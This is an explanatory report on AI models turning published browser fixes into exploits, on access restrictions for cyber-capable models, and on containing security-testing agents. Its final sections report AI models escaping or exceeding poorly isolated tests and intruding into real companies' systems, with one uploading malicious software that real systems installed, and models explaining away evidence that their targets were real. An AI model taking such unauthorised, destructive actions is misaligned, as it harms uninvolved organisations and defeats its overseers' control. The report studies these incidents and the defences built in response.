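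*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much Anthropic's models shorten this work, using 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each fix, the model received the code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and builds of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access, and the researchers removed the test that Mozilla's developers had published with the fix.

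Mythos Preview produced a test case that crashed the old build, but not the fixed one, for 14 of the 18 bugs. It turned eight of these bugs into exploits in about 12 hours of running time. The first exploit took just under an hour, and Mozilla shipped the fix for that bug to users 18 days after publishing it. Opus 4.8, a model then on general sale, used 11 bugs to crash the engine and exploited two. The researchers had turned off its safeguards for the test.

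This test also used the JavaScript shell, so it provides little evidence about the full browser. In October, three researchers at Epoch AI and four colleagues tested attacks on complete Firefox releases. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how they gave this task to GLM-5.3, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model could use only information that was public when each version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

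GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, a user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to receive a file from the user's computer. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

That $1,000 is half of what Anthropic paid per exploit with Opus 4.6, and it bought a much more capable attack. Opus 4.6 produced crude exploits for an engine without a sandbox, while GLM-5.3's exploit stole a file through the whole browser. However, the $1,000 doesn't cover most of the work. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal with a few thousand dollars couldn't have repeated exactly what they did, but somebody who already had such a set-up could attack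 each new version of the browser cheaply.

The six successes are also less independent than they appear. The attacks on the most recent versions all combined a bug from a published fix with the same unpublished vulnerability to get past Firefox's protections. Ament and colleagues reported that vulnerability to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, but haven't reported how GLM-5.3 performs against version 159.

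The same approach failed against Chrome, although the team also spent around $100,000 on it. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed, and they mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights were due in early November. Mythos Preview had already got past the extra layer of protection in Chrome's V8 engine in more than half of the ExploitBench tasks.

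Keeping the source code secret helps less than it used to. Xiao and colleagues repeated their experiment on 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, where Mythos Preview had to work from compiled programs. It built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had described 14 of the 21 bugs as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those.

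### How long does a head start last?

Anthropic and OpenAI give some defenders early access to their strongest models. This helps only until attackers have similar models, and no company can withdraw an open-weights model once people have downloaded it.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model, and the best closed models had reached that level six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a shorter average lag of four months across all abilities in early 2026.

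Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on an earlier generation of models and got a similar result. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

How far open models lag also depends on the task. On CyberGym, where a model has to trigger a known bug from a description, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. So open models have roughly caught up at reproducing bugs, although CyberGym is now too easy to separate the best models. They are still clearly behind at building exploits, but they are improving quickly. Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, scored 32% on ExploitBench when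 the US standards agency NIST tested it, beating GLM-5.2, the leading open model for such work in June.

GLM-5.3 comes closer to Mythos Preview itself. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) cites a test in which GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Mythos Preview had come out four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in six to twelve months. By late September, another Anthropic team, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models had arrived.

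A head start of roughly half a year gives defenders enough time to fix the bugs they have already found, but not to finish searching for others. The slowest of the critical Chrome fixes in the autumn releases took 83 days from report to release. But Mozilla had been running Mythos Preview and other models over Firefox for months when GLM-5.3's attacks succeeded with the help of an unpublished vulnerability.

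Some attackers may not have to wait for open models at all, if they can get stolen or resold access to closed ones.

### What attackers have done so far

The Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read the warning as an admission that governments could no longer keep such abilities out of malicious hands. The same month, according to a security consultant cited in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how to get around GLM-5.2's restrictions, which shows interest but doesn't establish what anyone has achieved.

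Z.ai released the weights of the stronger GLM-5.3 in August. On 6 October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model in more than a month. Blanco reports that Lambert saw this as weakening the case for banning open models. A month is a short time for attackers to plan and carry out an attack and for others to discover it and trace it to a particular model, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of what will happen in a year.

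As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed that attackers have used a browser vulnerability found by AI against real users. Nor has anyone confirmed that criminals have done what Ament and colleagues did with Firefox's published fixes.

Such attacks could have happened without anyone knowing. A victim may notice nothing, since the page loads normally. Even if investigators recover the exploit, it may not show how its author found the bug. Defenders credit Claude or Codex Security in public release notes, but attackers have reason to hide their use of AI. The lack of confirmed cases is decent evidence against a wave of crude mass attacks through browsers, which security companies would probably have noticed, but it tells us little about spyware vendors and intelligence services, which attack few people and try to stay hidden.

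Many criminals may also have little need for an exploit that chains browser bugs, even at $1,000, if they can break into poorly protected systems by simpler means.

### Who gains more?

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that security has until now favoured attackers, because a browser is too large to defend completely and an attacker needs to find only one weakness. It says browser makers never expected to eliminate exploits, so they tried to make them so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them, and too valuable for those attackers to risk losing in casual use.

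Cheap searching could end that disadvantage if it lets defenders examine all the code. Mozilla and Google also know their own code, have years of private bug reports, get the strongest models early, and already own the machines and test builds that a large search needs. When they fix a bug, no attacker can keep using it once users update, including any who had already found it, and it stays fixed unless a later change brings it back. An attacker's work therefore loses its value as users update.

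Some of these advantages are smaller than they seem. Anyone can read the source code of Firefox and Chromium, so access to it favours defenders mainly in closed-source products such as Windows. Even there, Mythos Preview has shown that it can work without the source. Early access lasts about half a year. The fixes are permanent, but once they are published, attackers can learn from them where to look for vulnerabilities.

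Attackers can skip most of the work that slows defenders down. They don't have to remove duplicates, agree on a severity rating, write a patch that works on every system, or get a developer's approval, and a false positive wastes only computing time. Browser makers have automated some of these steps, but people still review each fix. Even critical fixes often take weeks to reach a release, while GLM-5.3 built an attack in less than two days.

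Attackers need a complete chain, so defenders have more than one chance to stop them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a browser has 100 usable bugs in its page-handling code and 100 in its sandbox, and an attacker needs one of each. If defenders fix 90 in each group, the number of possible pairs falls from 10,000 to 100. The attacker still needs only one pair, but finding each bug now takes about ten times as much searching. If defenders fix every bug in either group, the bugs in the other are no longer enough for the attack. This is a good reason for browser makers to concentrate on sandbox escapes, as Mozilla did when it first built its harness. The vulnerability that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 was one link in several of GLM-5.3's attacks.

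The head start helps defenders only if both sides find the same bugs. If an attacker's weaker model finds only bugs that a defender's stronger model found months earlier, the attacker will always be too late. The frequent shared credits in Apple's June list suggest some overlap. But AFuzz often failed to find a known bug again with the same model and starting point, so an attacker who runs enough searches will sometimes find a bug that every defender missed.

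The balance probably also changes over time. In the short term, faster exploits and many published fixes favour attackers, especially while users wait for updates. In the longer term, defenders benefit if they remove old bugs faster than developers add new ones. Nobody knows whether this is happening yet, and Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how open models will affect the overall balance.

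Browsers are among the easier products to defend because they update themselves and their makers can ship an urgent fix within days. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly for this reason. But V8 runs inside many programs besides Chrome, including the desktop versions of Slack and Discord and a large number of web servers. After Google publishes a fix for a bug in V8, each program's developers still have to adopt it and get it to their users, so an exploit may keep working in those programs long after it stops working in Chrome.

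## What limits have been placed on the models and on the agents' runs?

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, so defenders had it before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 alongside Project Glasswing, a programme that gave access only to selected organisations that build or protect important software. Eleven organisations besides Anthropic joined at the launch, including the browser makers Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 others received access.

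### From one closed programme to tiers

In early June Anthropic extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. CyberScoop reported that the company was still unwilling at that point to release such a model to the public because it didn't have good enough safeguards.

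Anthropic released one about a week later, on 9 June. According to The Hacker News (2026), it turned a single model into two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, but software called a classifier checks each request. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted defenders and operators of critical infrastructure.

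Anthropic said it had spent months improving the safeguards and that they were now robust enough for a general release. It also said they were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes reacted to harmless requests. Passing a request to a weaker model is less restrictive than refusing it, because the user may still get useful help. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards and is much worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

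By the spring, OpenAI had a similar system called Trusted Access for Cyber. GPT-5.5 refused fewer requests from verified defenders, and OpenAI reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised offensive testing. In August it reorganised this access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (The Stack). Red members could use a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. That model had found two unknown vulnerabilities in V8 during testing that an attacker could combine, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, and Google later fixed one of them.

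On 6 October Anthropic also introduced tiers and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest one. The table shows both companies' rules as of early December 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's description of Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it allows | Models with relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Checking vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
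| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and building exploits | The same |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | The same |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Checking vulnerabilities, reviewing code, testing patches | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
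| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research | Also GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| OpenAI, Red with extra approval | Organisations already in Daybreak Red | The same | Also GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic's access tiers differ in what people may do, while OpenAI's also differ in which models people can use. An independent researcher can therefore use Anthropic's newest model with relaxed safeguards to check a suspected bug, but not to build an exploit. OpenAI relaxes safeguards for the same researcher only on less capable models. Neither company requires special approval for ordinary work such as reviewing code for mistakes.

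Both companies check applicants' identities. With some exceptions, Anthropic requires members to let it store their data to watch for misuse. It also works with the US government to review each application for its top tier. OpenAI runs a business identity check, then its own review of whether the applicant is suitable, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Buying other OpenAI products doesn't guarantee approval. By default, organisations can send requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface only from network addresses they have registered.

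### The case for restriction and the objections

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did. But they think attackers could gain more in the short term if AI companies release their models carelessly. In one of their examples, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. If anyone with an account could do that, far more people could carry out a serious attack.

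The restriction also gave browser makers some time to fix bugs. In April, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for the 271 bugs, before anyone outside the selected organisations could use a model of that class. If the model had been released publicly in April, others could have used it to find the same bugs before Mozilla fixed them.

The most obvious objection is that two private companies decide who can defend themselves with the best tools. Axios reported that organisations spent the two months after Glasswing's launch lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic's Dianne Penn acknowledged that Fable 5 would send some legitimate security work to the weaker model. Applying for an exemption and waiting for it is harder for a volunteer who maintains one of the libraries inside a browser than for a large company.

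Anthropic has tried to reduce this inequality. At the launch of Glasswing, it donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and invited open-source maintainers to apply for access. In August it added $35 million in Claude credits for groups that help maintainers secure their software (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Individual maintainers and bug bounty hunters can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. It aims to answer organisations that apply for Red Team Access within two weeks, but reviews currently take longer because of high demand.

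These measures help, but the tiers arrived six months after the largest companies got Mythos Preview.

Restrictions also make independent research harder. Lee and colleagues had to use an older Claude model in their browser benchmark because safeguards blocked the newer ones. The public therefore depends more on AI companies' own measurements of their strongest models.

Another objection is that the restrictions don't last. By late September an open-weights model, which anyone can download without applying, had roughly matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic had written in June that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber abilities were "around the corner". Unauthorised users can also get around restrictions, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that some reached the restricted Mythos model.

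This objection shows that restriction provides a delay of months, which Anthropic never denied. The delay was very useful to Mozilla, which already had a pipeline, and much less useful to projects that weren't ready to take advantage of it. There is now a stronger case for continuing to restrict exploit building, where the best closed models are still clearly ahead, than the reproduction of known bugs, where open models have roughly caught up. Both companies' rules partly reflect this, since they allow individuals to check vulnerabilities but reserve the most offensive work for organisations.

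### What finders publish, and when

Anthropic follows coordinated disclosure for the bugs Mythos Preview finds, so it keeps the details private at first. By April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the bugs, so Carlini and colleagues could describe only a few and left some affected projects unnamed.

This protects users, but outsiders can't check most of the claims, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. To make themselves accountable, they published a cryptographic hash for several of the secret findings. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document with a standard formula. Anyone who has the document can compute the string again, but nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or write a different document that produces the same string. When Anthropic publishes a document that matches a hash from April, readers will know that the company already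 had that exact document in April. Until then, readers can't tell from the hash whether the bug is real or serious.

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to its document once disclosure was complete, within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the bug to those responsible for the software. For a bug reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

In mid-July the announcement still showed only a hash for one of its main examples, a memory bug in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart. It's unclear whether Anthropic has since published the document behind this hash or the others. A long delay wouldn't necessarily break the promise, because the deadline is counted from the date Anthropic reports a bug, and human reviewers had to check the most serious bugs before Anthropic reported them. The announcement doesn't give that date for this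 bug, so outsiders can't work out the deadline from it.

A disclosure deadline pushes developers to fix bugs they might otherwise leave alone. But small projects may receive more reports than they can handle before the deadline, and publishing the details of an unfixed bug would help attackers. Carlini and colleagues said the volume of reports might also eventually force them to relax their human checks, and promised to announce any such change in advance.

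Browser makers have to decide how much to reveal about the bugs their own agents find. Google says it publicly documents every security bug that reaches Chrome's Stable channel, whether its own staff or an outsider found it. Mozilla points out that some browser makers assign no CVEs to bugs they find themselves.

Mozilla usually keeps bug reports private for months, but it published twelve about two weeks after announcing the 271 bugs. It cited the extraordinary interest in the subject and the urgent need for other software makers to act. It also hoped the reports would support its assessment of what the models could do.

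The fixes had already shipped, so opening the reports added risk only for users who hadn't installed the fixes. Secrecy protects these users less than it once did, because models can now build attacks from the published fix alone. A full report still saves an attacker some work, since it explains the bug and includes a test case. Opening a few reports and keeping hundreds closed therefore seems a reasonable compromise, because it let outsiders examine the agents' work while adding little risk for users.

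### Keeping the agents contained

Browser teams limit what their agents can access because an agent searching for vulnerabilities may run for hours without supervision and could use the same skills to do damage outside its task.

Google's agents work on locked-down machines without general internet access. Separate software intercepts every network request and allows it only if the requesting program has permission to contact that destination. Google also stops helper agents from changing the machine or opening files outside the source code directories they need. These rules suit Chrome's design because its searching agents only read code.

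Agents that test their ideas need more freedom. Anthropic runs them in containers isolated from the internet and other systems. Mozilla's account of its virtual machines doesn't mention network restrictions, though the machines may well have some.

A container or virtual machine isolates an agent only if it is configured correctly. In 2026 several companies discovered that their security tests weren't as isolated as they had thought.

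### Tests that reached real companies

Most of these tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. None involved searching a browser for bugs. The companies use the tests to measure how dangerous a model could be, so they run the models without the safeguards that ordinary users get.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered three organisations' real systems. Unlike OpenAI's models, they hadn't needed to break out, because someone had mistakenly left the internet connection open. The two organisations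 Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error too. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account.

Google's case became public later. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May, during a test run by the security firm Irregular. The models reportedly took no information. Google learned of the incidents at the end of July but decided it didn't need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them in September, after the Wall Street Journal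 reported them.

Irregular had also supplied the test environment in Anthropic's three cases. The Next Web therefore sees the main problem as the "evaluation supply chain", in which several AI companies depend on the same outside firm. A mistake by that firm can then affect competitors who each believe their own tests are secure. In a letter about Meta's incident (U.S. Senate, 2026), lawmakers called misconfigurations unacceptable when so much is at stake and asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents. Such a duty might have required Google to report its case in the summer.

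### Anthropic's second look at its own cases

Anthropic's first review missed some runs with internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident among them, in a January run of an early version of Opus 4.6. It then broadened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude examined the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

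In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which blamed the incidents partly on two faults in the models. One was "biased reasoning", in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and the other was recklessness in pursuing the task. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behaviour. The test instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and Claude's written reasoning kept describing the real systems as simulated. Anthropic said in September that it had relied too much on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

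Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python programs. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's systems. When Anthropic reran parts of this case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped without being told to when it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued in reruns, so the first result was probably partly luck. Anthropic has not yet studied the January case in the same depth.

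The assessment found no sign that the models had worked together, hidden their actions or pursued goals of their own. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

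Anthropic was judging its own models, and it had already revised its conclusions once. It has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate with access to staff and transcripts. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet.

### More than one barrier

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that failed, nothing else stopped the models. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and imposed new rules before the tests resumed. Testers must now check that the environment is isolated before every test, tell the model exactly which systems it may touch, and monitor its actions so that they can end a run that goes too far. Tests that need internet access require separate arrangements.

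Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Better isolation isn't a complete solution because some tasks require a connection, and safety then depends on monitoring and on the model's own behaviour.

Searching for browser vulnerabilities should be safer than these tests because the program being examined is on the same machine as the agent, so the agent can complete its task without contacting anyone. In three of Anthropic's cases, the model began looking elsewhere when it couldn't reach or solve its intended target.

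<br>

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, the group that tested Mythos Preview on browsers and other software, and found no further incident of similar severity. But the first review had missed a case, and other companies haven't published a comparable search of their browser runs. Google intercepts network traffic and restricts file access, which would still provide some protection if one of its other barriers failed, unlike a container that depends on one correct setting.
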